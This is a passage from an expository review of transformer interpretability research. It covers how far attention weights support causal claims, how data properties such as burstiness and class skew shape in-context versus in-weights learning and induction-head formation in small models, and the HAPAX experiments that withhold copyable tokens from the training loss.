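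*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) recounts a 2022 argument that the usefulness of attention may also depend on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of a word's importance already exist. Their objection is fair if the goal is to find which words mattered. But a gradient for each input word doesn't show which head moved the information or from which position, and attention patterns can at least suggest where to look. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need to be tested by ablation before they support a causal claim.

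### Raising attention to function words

If attention to a kind of word drives predictions, increasing it should affect them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in four small transformers that generate text from left to right. They targeted function words, which in their study meant articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. In every head and layer, they added a bias $\delta$ to the attention score $s_{ti}$ of each function word before the softmax:

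$$a'_{ti} = \frac{\exp(s_{ti} + \delta b_i)}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(s_{tj} + \delta b_j)}$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 for a function word and 0 otherwise. At the strongest setting, $\delta = 2$, the average weight on function words five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in Llama-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

The rise is smaller than we might expect. A bias of 2 multiplies each function word's exponential by 7.4, so in a row where function words had 30% of the attention, their share would rise to 76%. Some heads already gave function words nearly all their attention and had little room to increase it, which may explain part of the gap.

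| Model | Random seeds | Effect (positive is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | About +1.6 points at distances of 10–30 tokens, −0.3 at 40–90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. They report these effects as changes in "degradation", which they define in one experiment as the fall in attention with distance but use in another to mean worse predictions. They don't specify which meaning applies here. If they mean the fall in attention, the results provide little evidence about the models' answers.

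Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models could recall a made-up name from one of four similar facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the other three in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%, compared with about 25% by chance. Average attention at that distance was 82% lower than at five tokens in OPT and 90% lower in Llama, so the model that kept more attention also recalled better. This seems to contradict Dangal and Shakya's claim that the recall results are the opposite of what attention would predict.

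A comparison within each model gives their claim stronger support. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, attention fell but recall rose, from 36.0% to 84.0% in OPT and from 35.5% to 58.5% in Llama. However, as they point out, increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, and this could have made the right name easier to pick out.

Their measurements included a clear artefact at a distance of 100 tokens. Llama-3.2-1B's average attention was 13% of its five-token value at 95 tokens but 367% at 100, and OPT-1.3B showed a similar jump. Their sampling method landed on the first token, an attention sink, at exactly 100 tokens, so they left that distance out of their analysis.

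Dangal and Shakya also averaged attention over all heads and layers, which could hide a few important heads, and they used only two seeds for each Llama model. They measured the bias's effects up to 90 tokens away, but they checked that it had increased attention at only one distance, five tokens. At longer distances, an attention sink might have absorbed much of the change.

The bias also did not account for what each head was doing, whereas Lean Wang and colleagues improved GPT2-XL's accuracy by using separate multipliers for each head. So Dangal and Shakya's results are a reason to distrust averages over heads, but weak evidence about what a particular head's attention does.

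### A graded list of claims

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to judge a method as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so someone will always find an input where it fails. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For a single prompt, it helps to separate four claims that a researcher might make about the label "positive" at position 23. The table gives the minimum evidence needed to support each claim, using invented results for a prompt with a normal margin of 1.4.

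| Claim | Least evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The head read this token | The head's weights at the answer position, with the token positions checked | The head puts 0.67 of its attention on position 23 |
| The token could have mattered | A change to the token that changes the margin | Replacing "positive" with "negative" lowers the margin to −0.4 |
| The token did matter | Removal of the token's influence from the original prompt, compared with a control | Blocking all later positions from reading "positive" lowers the margin to 0.5, while blocking an unrelated word with similar attention lowers it to 1.3 |
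| The token mattered through this head | The same block in this head alone, compared with similar heads | The margin falls to 1.1 for this head and stays at 1.4 for the others |

Strictly, the weight in the first row shows that the head read a position, not which of the information stored there it used.

The second claim is weaker than the third because a replacement can have an influence that the original token lacked. Suppose a head does not attend to "positive" but attends strongly to "negative" wherever it appears. Swapping the labels would change the answer, although "positive" had contributed nothing. Huang and Chan separate the two cases by measuring the effect of changing the input in two ways. When they let the model recompute its attention, the test identifies words that could be useful to the model. When they hold the attention patterns at their original values, the test measures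 what the words' content contributed in the original context. In this example, the second test would show almost no effect.

Holding the attention patterns fixed misses any effect a label has by taking attention away from other tokens. The blocking test in the third row includes that effect.

The third claim could be true even if the head's pattern is irrelevant, so the fourth claim requires a test of the head itself. In the example, blocking the label everywhere lowers the margin by 0.9, while blocking it only in this head lowers the margin by 0.3, so much of the influence probably passes through other heads or indirect routes. If blocking it in this head had not lowered the margin, the researcher would still need to rule out backup heads before concluding that the head is irrelevant.

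A token can also influence the answer through one head but have no overall effect on it. If one head uses "positive" to raise the margin by 0.3 and another uses it to lower the margin by 0.3, blocking the label everywhere may leave the margin unchanged. The researcher can then say that the first head used the label to support "positive", but not that the label drove the prediction.

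## Comparing small models trained on different data mixtures

Whether a head attends to label tokens depends partly on the model's training data. Researchers study this by training models on different data and comparing where their heads attend. Training full-size language models this way is expensive, so much of the evidence comes from transformers with a few layers, trained on artificial sequences whose properties the researchers control.

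Any such comparison needs the same precautions:

1. Change one property of the data. This is harder than it sounds. If the number of sequences stays the same, adding more classes of item also means that the model sees each class less often.
2. Keep the model and the training budget fixed.
3. Test every model on the same probe prompts. If each model gets prompts from its own training data, a difference in attention may come from the prompts.
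4. Match heads by function. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model has no special relation to head 3 in another. The researcher scores every head, for example on its attention to the previous token, and compares the highest scorers.
5. Repeat the training from several random starting points, or seeds. Suppose the right label gets an average weight of 0.70 with one mixture and 0.60 with another. If single runs range from 0.45 to 0.85 with both, the difference could easily be chance.
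6. Save checkpoints throughout and compare whole training curves. At any one step, one model may simply be further along the same path than the other.

### The item-label task

In most of these studies, a sequence has labeled items followed by a test item. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with 1,623 classes and 20 drawings of each. Every sequence had eight demonstrations, each a drawing followed by its numeric label, and then a test drawing. The model predicts the label from the test drawing's position, so that is the answer position.

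In the basic version, each class keeps the same label throughout training. A model can then either find the test item's class among the demonstrations and copy its label (in-context learning) or store every class's label in its weights (in-weights learning). Both methods give the right answer on the training data, so researchers use probes to tell them apart. The table shows only two of the eight demonstrations. Class P had the label 24 throughout training, and class Q had 25.

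| Sequence | Demonstrations | Test item | Where the model can find the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | P → 24, Q → 25 | P | Demonstrations or weights |
| In-context probe | R → 0, S → 1, both new classes | R | Demonstrations only |
| In-weights probe | Q → 25, T → 31 | P | Weights only |

Chance accuracy differs greatly between the probes. For the in-context probe, Chan and colleagues compared only the scores of the labels 0 and 1, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. For the in-weights probe, they counted every label, so guessing is usually right 1 time in 1,600 and an accuracy of 5% is far above chance.

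### Data that favour in-context learning

Words in natural text tend to appear in clusters, a property called burstiness. In Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences, the test item's class and one other class each appeared three times among the eight demonstrations, so that a model couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. The remaining sequences used classes drawn at random.

| Change in the training data | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
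|---|---|---|
| Larger share of bursty sequences | Rises | Falls |
| More classes, from 100 to 12,800 | Rises | Falls |
| More variation within each class | Tends to rise | Falls |
| More skewed class frequencies | Falls | Rises for common classes, up to a point |

Within-class variation increased in-context learning, which surprised the researchers because it makes the test item harder to match to a demonstration. But it hampered in-weights learning even more. Giving each class several possible labels, with one label used consistently within a sequence, also increased in-context learning.

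The experiments on the number of classes show why changing only one property of the data is difficult. With more classes, each class appears less often, which by itself slows memorisation. Chan and colleagues compared models at the same number of exposures per class and found that the one with 1,600 classes was still much slower to learn them in its weights. To reach 12,800 classes, they rotated and flipped the drawings. Some characters look the same when rotated, so they ended up with more than one label, which may explain part of the gain.

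For the skewed data, the probability of the class with frequency rank $x$ was

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With 12,800 classes, the ten most common account for about 29% of draws at $\alpha = 1$ and about 94% at $\alpha = 2$. Training on uniform frequencies produced only in-context learning, and strong skew produced mostly in-weights learning. At $\alpha = 1$, a single model did both well, storing the common classes and using the demonstrations for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

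The architecture mattered too, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the in-context probe. These experiments all measured the models' answers, so they don't show how the models' attention differed.

### How attention changes when the induction circuit forms

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main effects in a network small enough to follow completely. It had two attention layers with one head each, so there was no problem of matching heads, and a small classifier at the end. The items were random vectors. Each class $k$ had a centre $\mu_k$, and each item was

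$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is a fresh random vector and $\varepsilon$ sets the variation within a class. Reddy could also vary the number of classes $K$, the skew $\alpha$, the number of times $B$ that a class appears in a bursty sequence, and the share of bursty sequences $p_B$. Sequences had eight demonstrations, and there were 32 labels in all.

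Raising $K$, $B$ or $\varepsilon$ increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning, and $\alpha = 1$ again allowed both. But whenever some sequences were not bursty, the network ended up with in-weights learning, since copying can't solve a sequence that lacks the test item's class. Chan and colleagues had found strong in-context learning with 90% bursty sequences, perhaps because they trained for less time relative to the difficulty of the task.

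Reddy suggests that memorising and copying compete to reduce the loss. More classes slow memorising and more copies speed up copying, and whichever method reaches a low loss first leaves little error for the other to learn from. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, describe a sharp switch to in-context learning as the training tasks become more diverse. A researcher who tests only two levels of diversity may therefore pick two on the same side of the switch and see no effect.

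To follow the attention patterns, Reddy added training sequences made entirely of new classes, which only in-context learning can solve. Reddy also averaged several measures over 1,000 test sequences. The table gives idealised values for three stages: even attention at the start, a random choice among the labels in the demonstrations, and perfect copying.

| Measure | Start | Random choice | Copying |
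|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: attention from a label to the item before it | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Layer 2: attention from the test item to all labels | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2: attention from the test item to the right label | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Probability of answering with a label from the demonstrations | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1 |

The real network at first moved slowly towards choosing at random, then switched abruptly to copying. Attention to the previous token and attention to the right label appeared together at the switch, as expected if an induction circuit had formed. Total attention to the labels had risen well before, so measuring only that total would date the circuit too early.

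A simplified version of the circuit shows why the change is abrupt. With $N$ demonstrations, the attention from the test item to the right label is roughly

$$a = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + 2N}, \qquad y = \gamma\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly layer 1 favours the previous token, and $\gamma$ is how strongly layer 2 matches the test item to what layer 1 copied. For eight demonstrations, the attention to the right label is:

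| | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| $\beta = 5$ | 0.06 | 0.95 |

Neither layer achieves much without the other, so the loss barely changes until both have begun to learn, and then it drops steeply.

Reddy also tested whether the slow stage is necessary. In the simplified circuit, removing the parameter that let the test item favour labels in general did not prevent the abrupt change. Another experiment used only eight labels and included all of them in every sequence, so picking a random label from the sequence was no better than guessing among all the labels. Only two of the six seeds learned to copy, while the other four slowly settled on a worse solution. Learning to answer with any label from the demonstrations seems to help the circuit form, even though general attention to the labels isn't required. A researcher who ran only one seed could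 have concluded either that the circuit forms on such data or that it doesn't.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer model on similar data for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context probe rose, peaked and then fell, while in-weights learning slowly increased and the training loss kept decreasing. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying could have solved all of them. The ranking of two data mixtures could therefore depend on when the researcher stopped training.

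The properties that had favoured in-context learning had separate effects on how high in-context learning peaked and how fast it then declined. More classes gave a higher peak and a gentler decline. Going from 10 to 20 drawings per class also raised the peak, but made the decline steeper. To separate these properties, the researchers compared two sets of 256,000 drawings. The set with 12,800 classes of 20 had a higher peak and a gentler decline than the set with 1,600 classes of 160. A skew of $\alpha = 1$ delayed the peak considerably, and with $\alpha = 2$ in-context learning never appeared.

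The circuits for in-context and in-weights learning may compete for space in the residual stream. Models with wider residual streams kept more of their in-context learning. When the training data allowed only one kind of learning, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. This suggests that width preserved in-context learning by reducing the competition, not simply by improving copying.

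Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, prevented the decline at moderate strengths for as long as the researchers trained. Applying it to the feed-forward layers or to the network that encoded the drawings helped, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. This also fits the competition account, since earlier research had located stored associations in feed-forward layers.

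The decline isn't universal, since Reddy's two-layer network kept its in-context learning. Reddy suggests that larger networks trained on a finite set of examples may slowly memorise them. The 2023 experiments used two seeds per setting and did not test a full language model, although the decline also occurred when the items were word vectors taken from LLaMA models.

### Attending to the right label for a different reason

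In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that heads in their models kept attending to the demonstrations after in-context learning faded. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer on data with 12,800 classes and two demonstrations per sequence. At the end of training, the models still copied a label from the prompt, but they used associations stored in the weights to choose which one.

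The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. It requires the right label to appear somewhere in the prompt, but the label doesn't have to be next to the right item. Two further probes reveal this behavior. The test item in each row is P, whose label in training was 24.

| Demonstrations | Answer from matching the item | Answer from the stored association |
|---|---|---|
| P → 24, Q → 25, as in training | 24 | 24 |
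| S → 24, Q → 25 | No matching item | 24 |
| P → 25, Q → 24, labels flipped | 25 | 24 |

When the correct label appeared next to an unrelated item, the final model scored it above the other label in 98.7% of sequences, compared with 50% by chance. When the correct label was absent, the model picked it from all 12,800 labels in only 0.08% of cases. When labels were flipped, the model's answers matched the demonstrations early in training and the stored associations at the end.

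The heads in layer 2 show the same shift. Late in training, they give the stored label about 0.8 of their attention on average, whichever item it is next to. On an ordinary prompt, such as the first row of the table, both an early and a late checkpoint attend mostly to the token 24, so the shift isn't visible in those patterns alone. When the labels are flipped, the early heads attend to 25 and the late heads to 24.

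The researchers kept one layer 2 head active at a time and set its attention weights on the two labels by hand, and the output followed the weights almost perfectly. An intervention like this can confirm that a head's attention to a label drives the prediction without showing why the head attended to that label.

A change in layer 1 caused the shift. While in-context learning was strong, layer 1 heads attended from each label to the item before it, as in an induction circuit. Later they attended from each label to itself. In the final model, removing layer 1's contribution to layer 2's keys lowered accuracy on the unrelated-item probe from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to the values lowered it to 59.3%. Removing its contribution to the queries lowered accuracy only to 95.4%. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on what layer 1 wrote at the label positions.

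The clearest evidence came from swapping weights between checkpoints. When the researchers put the final layer 2 into checkpoints from after the initial phase of training, the model behaved much as it had before the swap. When they instead fixed layer 1 at its weights from one checkpoint, behaviour stayed roughly as it was at that checkpoint. A layer 2 head can change from matching items to recalling associations with little relevant change in its own weights. A researcher who wants to match heads by function between two models therefore also has to look at the earlier heads that supply their keys.

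### How the two methods help each other

The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though it doesn't last. When the researchers randomised the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning worked, the model learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it a fixed layer 2 from the end of an ordinary run, where that layer had been recalling stored associations. A layer 2 from a run that never permitted in-context learning also helped, but only if it came from roughly 10 to 32 million sequences into training. After that, the layer was probably too specialised.

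Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a loss for four vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^* b^* c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^* b^* c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Each product stands for the array of all products of the vectors' entries, and the starred vectors are the values to be learned. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the later method needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ represent layer 2. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ together, and $\mu$ makes the later method slightly better in the long run. $d$ takes longer to learn because it has 160 entries, while the others have 20.

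In simulations, in-context learning rises and then disappears. The equation includes sharing, competition and different speeds by design, so this match is weak evidence. A prediction from the equation is more convincing. In-context learning persists when $\mu = 0$, which suggested that it might also persist in a transformer if copying from the demonstrations worked as well as recalling. When the researchers made the matching demonstration use exactly the same drawing as the test item, in-context learning no longer faded. In a 12-layer model with the same change, it showed no sign of fading during the run.

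### Attending by position

When prompts have a fixed format, a head can also attend to the right token because of its position. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, the same number of irrelevant tokens, $\ell$, came before the first trigger and between the copied token and the second trigger. With $\ell = 3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the token to copy is at position 5. A head can find the token to copy by matching the trigger or by position alone, going from position 9 to position 5.

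To distinguish an induction head from a head that relies on position, a researcher can put one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five after the pair. The second trigger stays at position 9, but the token to copy is now at position 3. An induction head attends to position 3, while a head that relies on position still attends to position 5.

Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of distances determines which mechanism their model learns. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of each distance, the relevant measure is

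$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

A single distance gives $R = 1$, ten equally likely distances from 5 to 14 give 0.17, and ten from 50 to 59 give 0.11. The model learns to match when $R$ is below one threshold and fails on some rearranged sequences when $R$ is above a second, higher threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. The proof covers one attention layer after a single large training step, with the previous token's identity supplied in the input. Experiments on synthetic data supported the prediction. For item-label tasks, the practical lesson is to vary the positions of the relevant demonstrations in both training and probes.

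### Repetition and the speed of learning

Some data properties may mainly change how soon an attention pattern forms. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the answer depends on one vector among $T$. The model has to learn both where to attend and how to turn that vector into the answer. If the relevant position's score exceeds the others by $\Delta$, its attention weight is

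$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

When attention is spread evenly over 512 positions, each position gets a weight of only about 0.002. The output weights therefore learn slowly, and attention gets almost no useful signal until they have learned something. After that, each improves the other, and the long plateau in the loss ends suddenly.

In their simplified model, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}/B$, where $d$ is the size of the vectors and $B$ is the number of times the relevant one appears in the sequence. For a two-layer transformer, they fitted

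$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.76\, d^{1.29}\, T^{0.80}\, B^{-0.80}$$

According to this fit, including the relevant vector four times instead of once shortens the plateau by about two thirds.

Repetition across sequences also speeds up learning at first. If the same special vector is the relevant one in a share $p$ of sequences, the plateau in the simplified model shortens by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2d + (1-p)^2}$, or about four when $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$. But later learning is slower, and more realistic models can overfit to the repeated examples.

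This can be reconciled with Chan and colleagues' finding that rarer classes favour in-context learning, because the tasks differ. Their models could memorise the classes instead of reading the demonstrations, and repetition makes memorising easier. Zucchet and colleagues' task can't be solved without attending to the right position, so repetition affects how fast that attention forms. To see whether a mixture changes the final pattern or only its timing, a researcher can align the curves at the point where each model reaches, say, 50% accuracy, as Reddy did across seeds.

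Sequence length also has a large effect on timing. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on an item-label task. They proved that, under their assumptions, 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. In experiments, only three of these became large, one for each step of the induction circuit. Training only those three gave almost the same loss curve.

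When only these three numbers can change, the time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the sequence length, so it would take about four times as long to appear if the number of demonstrations doubled. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every step uses the whole data distribution. Still, a model trained on longer sequences with a fixed budget could lack an induction head only because training ended too soon.

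### Patterns that appear in stages

When a task needs several attention patterns, heads may learn them one at a time. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on synthetic sequences in which each token depended on the previous twelve. Those twelve tokens formed three groups of four, and the most recent group had the most influence.

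| Training step | Where the heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly everywhere |
| 60 | All three mainly to the most recent group |
| 300 | Two to the most recent group, one to the middle group |
| 1,000 | One to each group |

At step 60 the heads look redundant, though they later learn different patterns. Which head diverges first depends on small initial differences, which is a reason not to match heads by index when comparing models. In a stripped-down model whose heads started with identical weights, the heads never separated and learned only the most influential pattern.

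Models trained on less data went through fewer stages. With 600 training sequences, the model attended mostly to the two most influential groups and gave little weight to the third, even after it began to overfit. So a model trained on a mixture with less of some kind of text may lack a pattern because it saw too few examples to learn it, even if the pattern would help on both mixtures.

The statistics of the data also affect how concentrated a trained model's attention should be. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer model that predicts the next state in a sequence from how often each state has followed the current one. Its second layer attends to every position that follows an earlier copy of the current state. After "A B A C A B A", equal attention to the three successors of A gives B two thirds of the weight and C one third,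 which matches how often each has followed A. In such a model, a low weight on any single token is not evidence that the head failed to find a match.

### What the small models leave out

In most item-label studies, every sequence has the same format and the training loss covers only the prediction for the test item, whereas language models usually learn from predicting every token. The items and labels also have no relation beyond their pairing, unlike in tasks such as giving an antonym or a capital city, where Yin and Steinhardt's results point to function vector heads. We may therefore learn little about such tasks from the data properties that produce induction heads in a small model.

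Researchers can't vary these properties separately in real text. Adding code to a training set, for example, changes how often names recur, how long documents are and how skewed the vocabulary is. Researchers can use small models to choose which of these differences to examine, but the size of an effect on handwritten characters doesn't predict its size in a language model.

Some results also depend on details of the small models. In the 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, two-layer, attention-only models developed in-context learning when they learned a separate vector for each position, but not when they used two other common ways of representing position. Larger models didn't need the separate vectors. Adding feed-forward layers didn't change the main result much, but with fewer drawings per class, in-context learning faded and then returned. In 2023, Singh and colleagues noted that nobody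 had documented in-context learning fading in large language models. They suggested that the many rare words and skewed frequencies of natural language might delay it.

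## Comparing language models trained on different text

Researchers can study how training data shapes attention in a full language model by training two copies on the same text but excluding some tokens from one copy's training signal. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this with two 1-billion-parameter models in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. One model learned from every token, while the other got no training signal from tokens it could have predicted by copying. The second model developed far fewer induction heads.

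### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. Both models processed the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, with the same settings and random seed. The HAPAX loss left out every token that completed a pair already present in the same context window. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the excluded positions are

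$$M = \{\, j : (x_{j-1}, x_j) = (x_{i-1}, x_i) \text{ for some earlier } i \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over the remaining positions $U$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The excluded tokens stayed in the text, so the model could still use them as context when predicting later tokens. The table applies the rule to some tokens of the sentiment prompt, with the answer "positive" added at position 35.

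| Token | Previous token | Earlier copy of the pair | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" (23) | colon | None | Yes |
| "Review" (25) | line break | Positions 12–13 | No |
| "The" (27) | colon | Positions 2–3 | No |
| "was" (29) | "acting" | None | Yes |
| "positive" (35) | colon | Positions 22–23 | No |

The word "was" had appeared before, but after a different word, so an induction head could not have predicted it. The rule excludes 11 of the 35 tokens here, about the same share as in the Pile, where it excluded 31.7% of tokens (13.2 billion).

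HAPAX removes a reason to copy and also rewards the model for avoiding repeated pairs. The mask excludes a position from the loss if the correct token already followed an earlier copy of the current token. At the positions that still count, the correct token is therefore never one that followed an earlier copy, so the model can reduce its loss by lowering the scores of all such tokens. At the final colon of the sentiment prompt, these tokens include both labels. This incentive matters for interpreting both the model's attention and its accuracy.

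### Fewer and weaker induction heads

Şahin and colleagues tested copying on 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens, each followed by a copy missing its last token. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at predicting the missing token was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

Learning from fewer tokens doesn't explain the drop. As a control, the researchers trained a third model that left out the same number of tokens from each context, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. They ran this control only for the first 5,000 of the 19,900 steps.

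Şahin, Feucht and colleagues then measured each head's induction score on repeated random tokens. According to their 2026 project page, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads scored above 0.80 at some point in training, and most of their scores rose suddenly early on and then declined. Only one head in the HAPAX model ever scored above 0.80, and the scores rose gradually. In an earlier version of the paper, the top ten heads averaged 0.61 in the ordinary model and 0.40 in the HAPAX model.

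Two further pairs of models, trained with other seeds and on different hardware, gave similar results. In the ordinary models, 8 and 9 heads scored above 0.80, compared with 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. The main comparison uses a single seed, so these runs are evidence that the difference isn't due to that seed alone.

The remaining heads also affected the output differently. The researchers replaced each top-ten head's output at the last position with its average on ordinary text and measured how the probability of the right token changed. Six of the ten HAPAX heads had been lowering that probability, compared with two in the ordinary model. We would expect this if the loss rewards avoiding repetition. The six heads act like the suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, which attends to a word and lowers its score.

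Some of these patterns may need very little training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into an untrained copy of the same model. The highest induction score in the copy rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The rise is small, but the heads that responded were also among the top induction heads of the fully trained model. Random initial weights may therefore predispose some heads to induction once an earlier layer supplies information about the previous token. Models also learn previous-token heads for other purposes, such as assembling words from their pieces.

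### Suppressing the pattern without suppressing copying

Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to prevent induction heads by adding the induction score to the loss as a penalty. When they calculated the penalty on random sequences, the induction pattern was absent on those sequences but still appeared on natural text. When they calculated it on the training text, the score fell on both, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads had learned to get the information from a position next to the penalized one.

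In the random sequence "cup tin oak fig cup", an induction head at the second "cup" attends to "tin". A head could instead attend to "oak", whose vector may carry information about "tin" because "tin" comes just before it. The induction score would then be zero even though the model copied "tin". A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't copy, particularly if its training directly targeted the score.

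Resetting heads was no more successful. Each time a head's score went above 0.3, the researchers gave it new random weights. A 160-million-parameter model then developed about three times as many high-scoring heads as it would have without the resets. As long as copying reduced the loss, training kept producing heads that could do it. HAPAX instead changes how much copying reduces the loss and leaves the heads free to adapt.

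### Accuracy on tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues next tested whether a model with weaker induction heads could still learn from demonstrations. They used 34 tasks that require something other than copying from the test item, such as naming a country's capital, with five demonstrations per prompt. In some of these tasks, many items share an answer, so the right answer often appears in a demonstration by chance. So they repeated the test with demonstrations that never contained the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

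| Tasks | Ordinary, usual prompts | HAPAX, usual prompts | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
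| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On the usual prompts, the HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. With the answer kept out, it did better on 26 of 28.

The second count probably overstates the HAPAX model's advantage, because every answer shown in those demonstrations is wrong for the test item. In a sentiment task with two labels, for example, all five demonstrations would show the wrong one. A model that avoids repeating the demonstrations' answers benefits from this without understanding the task any better. Şahin and colleagues also trained a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters. The HAPAX model in that pair scored 86.7% on sentiment when the demonstrations showed only wrong labels, but only 28.8% on the usual prompts, which suggests that it was avoiding the labels it had seen.

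Word forms and translation give cleaner evidence because their answers rarely repeat, so the two kinds of prompt give nearly the same results. The HAPAX model got 78.2% of past tenses and 76.6% of plurals right, while the ordinary model got 55.3% and 63.9%. These results count against the idea that a model needs strong copying before it can learn such tasks from demonstrations. But the ordinary model may lose some accuracy even on these tasks by wrongly copying an answer from a demonstration, a mistake that HAPAX discourages.

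The HAPAX model did much worse on several tasks. On the usual prompts, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 17.4% for sentiment, from 32.7% to 5.6% for news topics, and from 23.9% to 1.4% for naming the instrument a musician plays. The instrument task has only four possible answers, so most prompts contain the right one. The HAPAX model was also worse at writing a whole word in capitals, with 59.0% accuracy compared with 78.2%. This gap was the same in both settings, so avoiding repeated answers doesn't explain it.

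As expected, performance fell on tasks that require copying from the test item. Accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 19.1% at picking the first of three words and from 72.0% to 19.9% at picking out a person's name from a sentence. Among the copying tasks with a significant difference, the HAPAX model did better on only one.

### When the abilities appear

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads begin training with high induction scores, so the early induction stage might have been necessary for them to form. In the two additional pairs of models, however, accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3% until step 3,000 for both kinds of training, then rose at about the same time. Function vector heads still formed in the main HAPAX model and mattered for these tasks.

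One head in that model reached a high induction score, and it could still copy some random sequences. The experiment therefore shows that these tasks don't require most of the usual induction heads or their sudden appearance, but it can't rule out that one or two such heads are needed.

HAPAX also helps explain the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token, which Olsson and colleagues used to measure in-context learning. In the additional runs, the ordinary models' drop grew to a peak of 0.45 at step 1,600. For the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. When the researchers counted only positions that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model's drop no longer rose suddenly and did not differ significantly from that of HAPAX. The sudden rise therefore seems to reflect copying, and it is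 a poor sign of when a model learns the other tasks.

### A stricter mask

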